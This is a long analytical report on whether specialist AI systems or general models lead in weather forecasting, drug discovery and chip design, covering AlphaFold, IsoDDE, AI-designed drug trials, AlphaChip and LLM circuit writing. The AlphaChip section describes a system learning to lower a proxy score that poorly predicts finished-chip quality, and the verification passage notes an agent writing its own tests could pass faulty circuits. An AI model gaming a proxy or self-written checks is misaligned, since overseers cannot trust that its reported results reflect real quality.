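Specialist systems came first in medium-range weather forecasting by a wide margin. A serious flaw in the scoring could change that conclusion. Developers train these systems to reproduce ECMWF's analyses and then often score them against the same analyses, which contain errors. The conclusion would be in doubt if physics-based forecasts with good statistical correction matched independent measurements more closely than the specialist systems did, but WeatherNext 3's results for station winds make that unlikely.

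Some forecasting tasks are still open. Learned models match but don't beat physics-based models when forecasting two to six weeks ahead, and Rasp and colleagues left extreme rainfall for later work because it is too rare to score reliably. Climate projection is harder still, because no archive contains the weather of a much warmer world. Specialist systems will probably be first at these tasks too, since the data and the researchers are already in place.

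That expectation would be wrong if a general model forecast the weather one, three and ten days ahead better than the physics ensemble, using the same observations and without using or building a separate forecasting model.

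## Drug discovery

Unlike weather prediction, drug discovery has rich customers, but developers wait years to learn whether a new drug works. Specialist systems became superhuman before general models at predicting the structures of proteins, and probably at predicting how strongly molecules bind to them. No AI system is yet superhuman at deciding which protein a drug should act on, and clinical trials still take up much of the time between an idea and an approved drug.

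### Five tasks with separate thresholds

Most drugs are molecules that attach to a protein involved in a disease, called the target, and change how it behaves. A developer has to choose the target, work out its shape, predict which molecules will attach to it, design one that is also safe and practical to take, and test it in people.

Trials usually have three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I checks safety in 20 to 100 people. Phase II tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in 300 to 3,000.

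| Task | Method to beat | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Scientists' choices from genetics and laboratory studies | Share of drugs that work in Phase II |
| Predicting structure | The best earlier prediction methods | Distance between predicted and measured atoms |
| Predicting binding | Physics simulation | Error against measured binding strength |
| Designing the molecule | Chemists working without AI | Time and cost of a candidate that is at least as good |
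| Running trials | Current practice | Time and cost from first dose to approval |

Laboratory experiments provide the correct answers for structure and binding, so a system can be superhuman at predicting both and still be less accurate than an experiment.

### AlphaFold and its successors

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure this shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this can take months or years.

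AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It begins by collecting similar sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across those species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other. A neural network uses these clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, then works out a position for every atom. In a blind contest that year, AlphaFold 2 beat all other methods by a wide margin. The best-known general model at the time, GPT-3, was no real competition in structure prediction, so the specialist system came first.

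In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) thinks the problem suited AI unusually well. Decades of experiments had supplied correct answers, and proteins fold in such similar ways across species that a model can pool information from very distant relatives. Public money had paid for much of the experimental work, as it had for the weather archive.

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. It starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. It is less reliable on molecules unlike those in its training data, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding new drugs.

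### What Isomorphic's engine adds

Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up in 2021 to turn this research into medicines, announced its drug design engine, IsoDDE, in February 2026. According to Dubach, IsoDDE placed the small molecule correctly in 50% of the least familiar cases in a public benchmark called Runs N' Poses, compared with about 23% for AlphaFold 3. The gap was smaller on more familiar structures (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

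Isomorphic Labs (2026) also tested IsoDDE on 334 pairs of antibodies and the molecules they attach to. IsoDDE made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

IsoDDE's main addition is to predict how strongly a molecule binds, which AlphaFold 3 does not do. The best method without AI is a physics simulation called free energy perturbation. It gradually changes one molecule into another, both inside the protein and in water, and works out how the change affects the energy of binding. At room temperature, with energy in kilocalories per mole, the ratio of the two molecules' binding strengths is

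ratio = e^(energy difference ÷ 0.59)

An error of one kilocalorie per mole makes the predicted binding strength wrong by a factor of about five, which is enough to make chemists pursue the wrong molecule.

Isomorphic Labs reports that IsoDDE beat all other learned models on three public benchmarks of binding strength and can be more accurate than physics simulations. Unlike the simulations, IsoDDE doesn't need a measured structure of the protein. These results would make IsoDDE superhuman at predicting binding, at least for the kinds of molecules in those benchmarks.

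IsoDDE can also find places on a protein where a drug might attach. For 15 years, researchers believed that the protein cereblon had one main site for drugs. A laboratory study published in 2026 found another, which stays hidden until a molecule binds there. IsoDDE located both sites from cereblon's sequence alone. The laboratory had already found the second site by then, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction confirmed later.

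Outsiders can't run IsoDDE or see how it works. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, compared the advance to an AlphaFold 4 in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details". Outsiders also don't know how much private data Isomorphic used. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to drug companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team is making large gains with public data.

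If Corso is right, an open competitor could match IsoDDE fairly soon, and frontier labs could train on the same data. If IsoDDE's advantage came from private structures, a competitor would have to buy or repeat the measurements.

### Designing a molecule

The Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine used AI to design the drug rentosertib. Its software first proposed a protein called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, another AI system then used TNIK's structure to generate molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with one part of the protein and had a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket nearby. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from discovering the target to choosing a molecule for further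 development at about 18 months.

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports an average of 13 months from starting a project to nominating a candidate, compared with an industry norm of 2.5 to 4 years. That is well past the threshold for speed, but a candidate found quickly can still be a bad one. DSP-1181, usually described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, took less than a year of exploratory research instead of about 4.5 years. It entered trials in January 2020, and its developers dropped it two years later.

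Besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough and avoid acting on other proteins. According to Shaywitz, more than a million known molecules bind to a biological target, but there are only thousands of marketed drugs. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender, also notes that work on binding considers only some of the properties a drug needs.

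Phase I results are the best evidence on the quality of AI-discovered drugs. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I. The FDA's figure for all drugs is about 70%. AI may be producing safer molecules, though its users may also have picked easier targets. Specialist systems design candidates faster than chemists do without AI, but the evidence does not yet show that they design better ones.

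### Choosing the target

Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, warns that the industry is getting good at making keys "for the wrong locks". Many drugs fail in Phase II because acting on the chosen protein doesn't help patients, and better chemistry can't fix that. Shaywitz, who recounts Koller's argument, adds that drugs also fail for other reasons, such as not reaching the diseased tissue.

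According to the FDA, roughly 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II and 25–30% pass Phase III. A drug has to pass all three, so its overall chance of success is the product of these rates. The table uses 27.5% for Phase III.

| Scenario | Phase I | Phase II | Share that pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical drug | 70% | 33% | 6.4% |
| Safer molecules | 85% | 33% | 7.7% |
| Better targets | 70% | 50% | 9.6% |
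| Both | 85% | 50% | 11.7% |

Even a perfect record in Phase I would raise the overall success rate only to 9.1%. Phase II has much more room for improvement, and Bender's review, co-written with Shaywitz, also found that better results there would help most. Bender and Shaywitz complain that AI work is concentrated on finding molecules because that is where the data is.

Choosing drug targets is hard for AI because feedback is slow. Someone who chooses a target for Alzheimer's disease may wait years for a trial result, because the disease progresses slowly and faster computers don't change that. Laboratory tests on cells give quicker answers, but they are useful only if they predict what will happen in patients, and collecting more data from a poor test doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

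Companies have responded by concentrating on familiar targets. By Koller's count, about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

General models may have more to offer in drug discovery than in structure prediction, because much of the evidence about a drug target is scattered across papers, genetic studies and reports of failed trials. A model that has read all of them could find a connection that specialists in one disease would miss. Neither general nor specialist systems are superhuman at drug discovery yet, and there is little reason so far to expect either to get there first.

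### What the trials have found

Among drugs with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-generated molecule, rentosertib has the best published clinical evidence. After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people, the drug was tested on patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes this 12-week trial in China, which randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 72–83% of patients in the three dose groups, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

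The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. The average change was +98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and −20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

The difference is about 119 ml, with a range of roughly −10 to 250 ml if we combine the two intervals and treat the groups as independent. The result is encouraging, but a drug with no effect could occasionally produce it by chance, particularly when researchers test three doses. Insilico's Phase III trial should show whether the drug works. The company dosed the first patient in September 2026 and will follow about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres through a year of treatment, with the main results expected in October 2029.

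Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to approval. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports Phase III results from nearly 3,000 patients. In a direct comparison, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, an existing pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027.

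It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the target was already known. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Any credit AI gets should go to specialist software, since Nimbus identified the compound in 2020.

Another candidate, Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody GB-0895, is in two Phase III trials of 786 people each. The company used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body.

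#### Failures and a merger

BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but did not relieve itching or inflammation, and the company cut 180 jobs. Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment in Phase I. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but a blood marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen.

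Results were less clear for Recursion's REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. IntuitionLabs reports that lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. But Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports little evidence that the drug worked, and Recursion dropped it in May 2025 along with two others. Six months earlier, Recursion had completed a $688 million all-stock takeover of its rival Exscientia. The combined company has since reported better results for REC-4881, a drug for an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps. The median patient's polyp burden had fallen by 43% after 13 weeks.

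These cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. A conference analysis cited by IntuitionLabs found that 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials, but only eight had completed Phase II. The 2024 analysis put AI drugs' Phase II success rate at about 40%, near the industry's usual level. If that is the true rate, at least five of eight drugs would succeed 17% of the time by chance.

### How one patent can repay a model

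One successful drug can repay a large model budget because its patent stays valuable even if a better model appears. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib. The company estimates peak sales of up to $6 billion a year if regulators approve the drug for every planned use, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*.

An AI system that raises the success rate of many drugs could be worth even more. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, estimates in MedCity News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO* that AI could double the industry's success rate from about 8% to 16%. Suppose a company takes 20 candidates into trials and each approved drug earns $5 billion in profit. At 8% it can expect 1.6 approvals and at 16% it can expect 3.2, so the improvement is worth $8 billion. (The 20 candidates and the $5 billion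 are invented, and the calculation ignores the years of waiting.)

Isomorphic has raised almost that much, $7.7 billion, in rounds of $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. Upfront payments from its first two partners, Eli Lilly and Novartis, came to $82.5 million, about 1% of that total. The partners owe much more if the drugs succeed, so Isomorphic's income from these partnerships also depends mainly on the drugs.

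Investors have paid for all this before the company has dosed a patient. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. In its November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology but did not name a candidate or give a date for the first trial. Five years without a trial is not unusual, since the median company in the analysis of 117 drugs took 6.5 years from its founding to reach Phase I.

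The rest of the field is also well funded. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites PitchBook's figure of more than $40 billion in venture capital for AI drug companies this decade. Insilico had permission to begin human trials of 13 drugs by April 2026. Recursion lost $117.5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and had $665 million in cash left, enough for about a year and a half of similar losses.

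A patent does not guarantee large sales. Bristol Myers Squibb expected Sotyktu to be a blockbuster, but it brought in only $291 million in 2025, three years after its launch. The patent model also gives companies little reason to pay for some of the most useful research. Shaywitz cites drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell's argument that the owner of a molecule can keep much of its value, while a better laboratory test for choosing targets may help competitors as much as the company that developed it. WindBorne has the same problem with weather balloons. In drug discovery, the problem affects choosing targets, the task where AI most needs help.

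### The break-even transfer share

Spread over five years, Isomorphic's $7.7 billion would come to about $1.5 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's R&D expense of $19.18 billion in 2025. The break-even transfer share, the fraction of general research that would have to help drug discovery as much as direct spending does, is therefore 8%. It rises to 13% if Isomorphic spends the money in three years. If OpenAI's spending on research compute reaches $25 billion in 2026, as its plans suggest, the five-year figure falls to 6%.

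But Isomorphic also has to pay for chemistry, laboratory tests and, soon, trials. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) puts the cost of developing a drug at up to $2.6 billion. At that price, $7.7 billion would pay for about three drugs. If only a fifth of the money goes to models, which is a guess, Isomorphic spends about $300 million a year on them and the break-even share is 1.6%. A frontier lab could plausibly reach that share on tasks that mostly involve reading and reasoning. It is harder to say whether it could for predicting structure and binding, because the calculation leaves out the earlier investment in AlphaFold.

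For the whole job of bringing a drug to market, the specialist side should include the drug industry itself, which MedCity News says spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Even $200 billion is ten times OpenAI's R&D expense, so the break-even share would be over 1,000%. A frontier lab can't get drugs approved through general research alone, so it will have to use the industry's laboratories and trials or pay for its own.

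### The general labs move in

Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its model for researchers, in October 2025. It later bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, as first reported in Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*, the company was eight months old and had no publicly known product. It had fewer than ten people, nearly all of whom had been computational biologists at the drug company Genentech. The price, more than $40 million per person, suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect general research to produce this expertise as a by-product. The formula counts the purchase as direct spending on the field, and the amount is about a quarter of what Isomorphic would spend in a year.

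Claude Science followed in 2026, a workbench that connects Claude to the databases, laboratory software and computing power that drug researchers use. A scientist can ask it to screen for a promising compound, and it plans the analysis, runs it and returns the results. OpenAI sells competing tools for drug and medical research, and in January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic launched products for healthcare providers within a week of each other.

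These products make general models useful in drug discovery even if they can't predict structures well themselves, because they can run a specialist model such as Boltz-2 for that step. Isomorphic, a specialist company, also says its prediction models now work with agents that reason about biology. If those agents run on a general model, the resulting drugs are partly due to that model.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between an unaided general model and AlphaFold 3 or IsoDDE. Such a comparison would be easier to arrange than in weather prediction, because the output is short enough for a language model to write. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 non-hydrogen atoms, so its structure takes about 7,200 coordinates. A fair test would use newly measured structures and allow no specialist tools. If the general model won, specialists would no longer lead in structure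 prediction. Until someone runs such a test, the specialists' head start and the nature of the data both favour them.

### The whole job

No AI system is superhuman at bringing drugs to market. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of October 2026.

Faster design shortens drug development only modestly. Insilico's 13 months is 1.4 to 2.9 years faster than the industry norm. Narasimhan puts the usual path to approval at about 12 years, so the saving is 12–24% of the total. He expects AI to cut the 12 years to seven or eight, but also estimates that 60% of the time goes to experiments in cells, animals and people, which AI can't speed up. Those experiments would take 7.2 years, so his forecast requires AI to remove nearly all the remaining time. His seat on Anthropic's board is another reason to treat the forecast as optimistic.

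Many of the delays that AI can remove come from paperwork, data handling and coordination, and general models are better suited to this work than specialist systems. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor who spoke to Primack and Rychlewski, expects AI to help with statistics and regulatory documents but not with the expensive work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. If he is right, most of a trial's cost would remain even with a very good general model.

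Drug companies will most likely use general models to organise the work and specialist systems for the chemistry. General models might then be the first to count as superhuman at the whole job, but only if the job's overall output improves. An improvement should show up in Phase II. If AI raised the success rate there from 40% to 60%, it would take about 40 completed trials to be reasonably sure that the difference was real, five times as many as the conference analysis found.

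## Chip design

Chip designers can check most changes on a computer within hours, while drug developers may wait years to learn whether an idea works. Quick checks help general models, which have made more progress in chip design than in weather prediction or structural biology. The distinction between specialist and general systems is also changing. In 2026 Ricursive, a specialist chip-design company, trained its own general model, and Synopsys, one of the two largest sellers of chip-design software, agreed to build a product on a general model from OpenAI.

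### The stages and their checks

Architects first plan the chip, deciding, for example, how many processing units it needs and how data will reach them. Engineers then describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog. This description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. A verification team looks for mistakes in the code, because fixing one after manufacture can take months. Software then converts the code into logic gates, and other programs place the gates on the chip and wire them together. Engineers also simulate physical effects such as heat before the design goes to the factory.

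| Stage | Automatic check | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Simulated speed on the programs the chip should run | Nobody knows exactly which programs will matter in two years |
| Circuit code | Tests, or a proof that two versions behave identically | Tests miss cases |
| Verification | Share of the circuit's code and states that the tests reach | Full coverage can still leave a misread specification undetected |
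| Placing and wiring | Wire length, power and signal delays in the finished layout | Slow for large blocks |
| Heat and stress | Physics simulation | Slow |

Testing speed matters because a model that learns by trial and error needs many attempts. If testing a small piece of circuit code takes ten seconds, 1,000 computers can score a million attempts in under three hours. If placing and wiring a large block takes six hours, the same computers need 250 days to score a million attempts. Developers who want to train a model on placement therefore score most attempts with a rough estimate. The best-known specialist system in chip design is an example of how that can go wrong.

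### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip places macros, the large ready-made components of a chip, most of which hold memory. It divides the chip into a grid and groups the much smaller standard cells into clusters. A neural network places the macros one at a time, and a separate program then positions the clusters as if forces were pulling connected parts together. The network receives a score only after both steps. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to make layouts with good scores more likely, and what it learns from laying out some chip blocks can help it lay out others.

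The score is a proxy cost, which is better when lower. With the weights that Google's engineers recommended to outside testers, it is

proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly parts are packed, and congestion measures how many wires must pass through the same space. All three are quick estimates made before the wires are routed.

In 2021 Google's researchers reported in *Nature* that the method took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as human ones on every important measure, including power and area. They also reported better results than two conventional methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer and fewer harmful ones as it runs. RePlAce is an academic program that treats the parts of a chip like electric charges that repel one another.

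#### The critics' tests

A group led by researchers at the University of California San Diego tried to reproduce this. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply from AlphaChip's creators, objected that the group had skipped the pretraining on other blocks, used too little compute, perhaps stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technologies than Google had used.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised with results up to late 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated their work with these objections in mind. They started from the pretrained weights that Google released in 2024, added 7-nanometre designs, doubled the recommended amount of training, and raised the number of processes gathering experience from 26 to 256. Google had used 512, but its own researchers had written that more of these processes speed up training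 without improving the result.

The next table gives the results for BlackParrot, an open-source design with four processor cores and 220 macros, in an older 45-nanometre technology. Cheng and colleagues counted one graphics chip as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Proxy cost | Finished wiring (metres) | Power (watts) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip with Google's pretrained weights | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | 21,507 |
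| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | – |

The human experts' layouts have the worst proxy cost, the score AlphaChip was trained to lower, but their finished wiring is 22% shorter than AlphaChip's. Density and congestion make up over 90% of AlphaChip's proxy cost, so the training rewards spreading the parts out more than shortening the wires. AlphaChip learned what its developers rewarded, but the reward poorly predicted the quality of the finished chip.

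BlackParrot is one of the designs on which AlphaChip did worse. Across three designs and three manufacturing technologies, AlphaChip had less total excess delay (signal delay beyond the target) than simulated annealing in six of nine cases, but annealing had shorter wiring in seven. On the 45-nanometre version of Ariane, a smaller processor, AlphaChip had about a quarter of the excess delay of Cadence's placer. On the two larger designs, human experts did better overall in five of six cases.

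The tests don't establish how AlphaChip performed inside Google. Its run on BlackParrot took 64 hours, but that doesn't refute the six-hour claim, because Cheng and colleagues expected their hardware to be about 2.6 times slower than Google's. They also left out a newer version of AlphaChip that uses a conventional placement program, because they wanted to test the original method. Google has used AlphaChip on several generations of its own AI chips, so the layouts are unlikely to be bad. But outsiders can't compare them with the layouts Cadence's program would have produced, and as of November 2025 Google had not released all the code and data behind the *Nature* paper.

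AlphaChip may well have beaten Google's engineers at laying out blocks of Google's chips. To be superhuman, it would also have to beat the best non-AI methods, including the placer Cadence has sold since 2019. It usually fails to do so on the public designs.

### The tools that companies buy

Synopsys's DSO.ai (2020) and Cadence's Cerebrus (2021) use AI to tune the settings of chip design software. The software has hundreds of settings, such as how hard to work on shortening delays before saving power, and engineers used to tune them by experience. DSO.ai and Cerebrus run the software many times with different settings and learn which combinations work. They optimise the finished result more directly than AlphaChip does, but conventional programs still place the components.

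Synopsys traces its product to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Synopsys managers gave a new team six months to build a first version. Fearing that chip-design experts would think too incrementally, they recruited reinforcement-learning engineers who had never worked in the field. So, as in weather forecasting, general AI research helped a specialist system.

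Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had taken 100 designs to manufacture with DSO.ai. When Cadence launched Cerebrus, it advertised up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better power, speed and area. Both sets of figures come from the sellers, and Cadence's are best cases. Licences for design software often restrict customers from publishing comparisons. Even Cheng and colleagues, who needed Cadence's permission to release their scripts, say they were not benchmarking the commercial tools. Their figures for Cadence's placer are the closest to independent ones, but they don't cover Cerebrus. The wide use of these tools is decent evidence that they beat manual tuning, but much weaker evidence of how large the gain is.

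### General models learn to write circuits

In an early attempt to adapt a general model to chip design, Nvidia trained Meta's Llama 2 further on the company's internal chip documents and code (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023, *ChipNeMo*). The largest version beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design tools, and it was competitive at summarising bug reports. The further training used less than 2% of the compute originally used to train Llama 2. ChipNeMo's advantage came from private documents that GPT-4 had never seen, and its tasks were mostly office work that supports chip design.

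In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores each proposal automatically and builds on the best ones. Google included the circuit change in an upcoming AI chip, but the gain was modest because software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve's changes to ordinary code had larger benefits. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and a faster routine for multiplying matrices cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

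#### Results from 2026

AI models were mediocre at writing circuits from scratch in early 2026. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reported that the best models solved 60–65% of the problems in the VerilogEval benchmark in a single attempt. Those problems average only 16 lines of code, while the modules in ChipBench, a newer benchmark, average 62 lines and 14 times as many gates. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reported in March that frontier models still scored fairly low on a third benchmark, Nvidia's CVDP, which has 783 problems in 13 categories, including fixing bugs and writing tests.

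Such a model can do much more when its work is reliably checked. If a design needs ten blocks and the model gets each one right 65% of the time, it gets all ten right only 1.3% of the time. If it can make five attempts at each block and a test catches every failure, that rises to 95%, assuming optimistically that the attempts fail independently. An agent that can run good tests and correct itself is therefore much more useful than one would expect from its single-attempt score.

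Researchers have also combined the two kinds of model. *ACE-RTL* (2026) describes a system in which a model trained on 1.7 million samples of circuit code writes the design and a frontier general model helps reason about it. Its developers wanted both because models trained only on circuit code tended to lack general ability.

By the autumn, general models were working on commercial chips. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI developed Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running models, in about half the usual time with AI assistance. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published that November, OpenAI reports that its models improved Jalapeño's computing blocks and then did similar work on AMD's hardware. It also used them to optimise processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard, and to design one from a written specification. In a paper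 that *CHIA* (2026) cites, the start-up Verkor reports that it used an agent to build an AI accelerator in 80 hours.

These results are strong evidence that general models can do real design work, but OpenAI calls the improvements "expert-level", which falls short of superhuman. A model can improve a circuit without being better than the engineers who designed it, because they may have stopped once it was good enough. Nobody designed Jalapeño without AI for comparison, so the halved schedule may be partly due to the team or the simplicity of the chip. Verkor's 80 hours can't include manufacture, which takes months.

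Verification has received less attention than writing code, although the two depend on each other. If an agent writes both the circuit and its tests, it can misread the specification the same way both times, and the faulty circuit will then pass. The November benchmark *DVBench* (2026) is more demanding than most because it tests agents on real verification work from start to finish.

#### Who owns the verifier

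In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate Synopsys's tools as an expert engineer would. According to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, OpenAI will license the tools to develop the model, and the companies will share the revenue. Under the rule for borderline cases, GPT-Synopsys counts as a general model with extra training.

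OpenAI could not easily have trained a model for chip design on its own, because the programs that measure whether a layout works belong mainly to Synopsys and Cadence, and a lab needs a licence to train a model with them. These programs are the specialist companies' most valuable asset, and they will keep their value even if a general model becomes the best user of them. Customers' designs will not be used to train the model, which limits what the labs gain. Design & Reuse mentions early work with leading chip companies but no results.

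### Ricursive

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led Google's work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. According to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, they aim to cut chip design from years to weeks. The company trained a language model from scratch to power its design platform, rather than building a better AlphaChip. In November 2026 it released a general-purpose variant of the model, Ripple-65B Preview, for anyone to download and use.

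Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that development cost $32 million in total, including the experiments, the artificial training data and the final training run. The model has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, including extra code. It scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. Reflection's Beam, a US open-weight model with nearly eight times as many parameters, scored 80.1, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 56.4.

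The cost is believable. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Ricursive used its chips at 40% of peak speed. On chips that peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second, pretraining would need about 3.3 million chip-hours, or $6.5 million at $2 an hour. That is a fifth of the total, within the range that Denain and Wu's figures give for other developers. However, the list of costs doesn't mention salaries, which may be extra.

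Ricursive's claim to have matched Beam for a tenth of the cost is less well supported. It assumes that Reflection spent its entire reported compute commitment, $150 million a month, on Beam during two months of training. Ricursive also started from a free method, published by the Allen Institute for AI, for testing changes on small models before scaling them up. Its own changes then cut the compute needed for a given level of coding skill by up to a factor of 16.

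The benchmark comparison covers only US open-weight models and leaves out the strong Chinese ones and every closed frontier model. Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026) adds that Ripple trails Inkling 2 Small, another recent Western open model, on other tests. Ripple is a good coding agent for its size and price, but there is no sign that it competes with the best general models.

#### Drawn towards generality, or able to afford it?

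Chip design may put pressure on specialist systems to become more general. Designing a whole chip means reading specifications, writing code, running tools and interpreting their reports, and a network that only places blocks can't do any of that. The agreement between Synopsys and OpenAI and the design of *ACE-RTL* both support this interpretation. But the pressure seems to depend on the kind of work. Vinci, which simulates the physics of chips, uses AI trained for physical simulation, just as weather forecasters have kept their narrow models.

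The other reading is that a useful general model has become cheap enough for a specialist to own. Ricursive had raised $335 million by January 2026, and Ripple cost about a tenth of that. Falling costs don't explain why the company built its own model when it could have adapted an open-weight one. At ChipNeMo's ratio, further training on a base the size of Ripple would have used less than $130,000 of compute.

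Ricursive wanted a language model for its chip design work and could afford to train its own. It probably didn't adapt another company's model because it wants to become a full AI lab. The company says it wants to develop models, software and chips together and to "scale toward the frontier", and it fitted Ripple's design to the hardware the model runs on. A company that designs AI chips also learns something from training a model on them.

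Ricursive has published no chip-design results for either version of the model. A useful test would compare its internal model, an adapted open-weight model and a frontier model on the same circuit, with the same tools and compute. If the internal model did best, owning a general model would look worthwhile for other specialist companies, but if the frontier model did, Ricursive would have done better to pay for access to it.

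In this case, investors in chip design paid for a general model that programmers can now use for free. This reverses the usual pattern, in which programmers and office workers pay for a general model that scientists can then use.

### What a better design is worth

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of designing a chip at $200–250 million in 7-nanometre technology and $600–650 million in 3-nanometre technology, with labour making up 50–70%. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it has a reason to stress the expense. By its figures, AI that halved labour costs would save $150–230 million on each 3-nanometre chip, several times what Ripple cost.

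Finishing a chip design sooner can be worth more than the design costs. A leading-edge design takes 18 to 36 months. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing that a new chip would do for 30% less. Each month of delay then costs the lab $250 million, so finishing nine months earlier saves $2.25 billion, over three times the cost of the design. These numbers are invented, but $10 billion a year is not extravagant, since OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

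Frontier labs have a stronger reason to improve chip design than weather forecasts or drugs. They are among the largest customers for better chips, and cheaper compute also speeds up the automated AI research they are racing to develop.

### Who is funding the specialists

Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026) reports that investors, including Nvidia's venture arm, valued the company at $4 billion less than two months after its launch. It had fewer than ten employees and hardly any product to judge, so the valuation rested on the founders and the size of the market.

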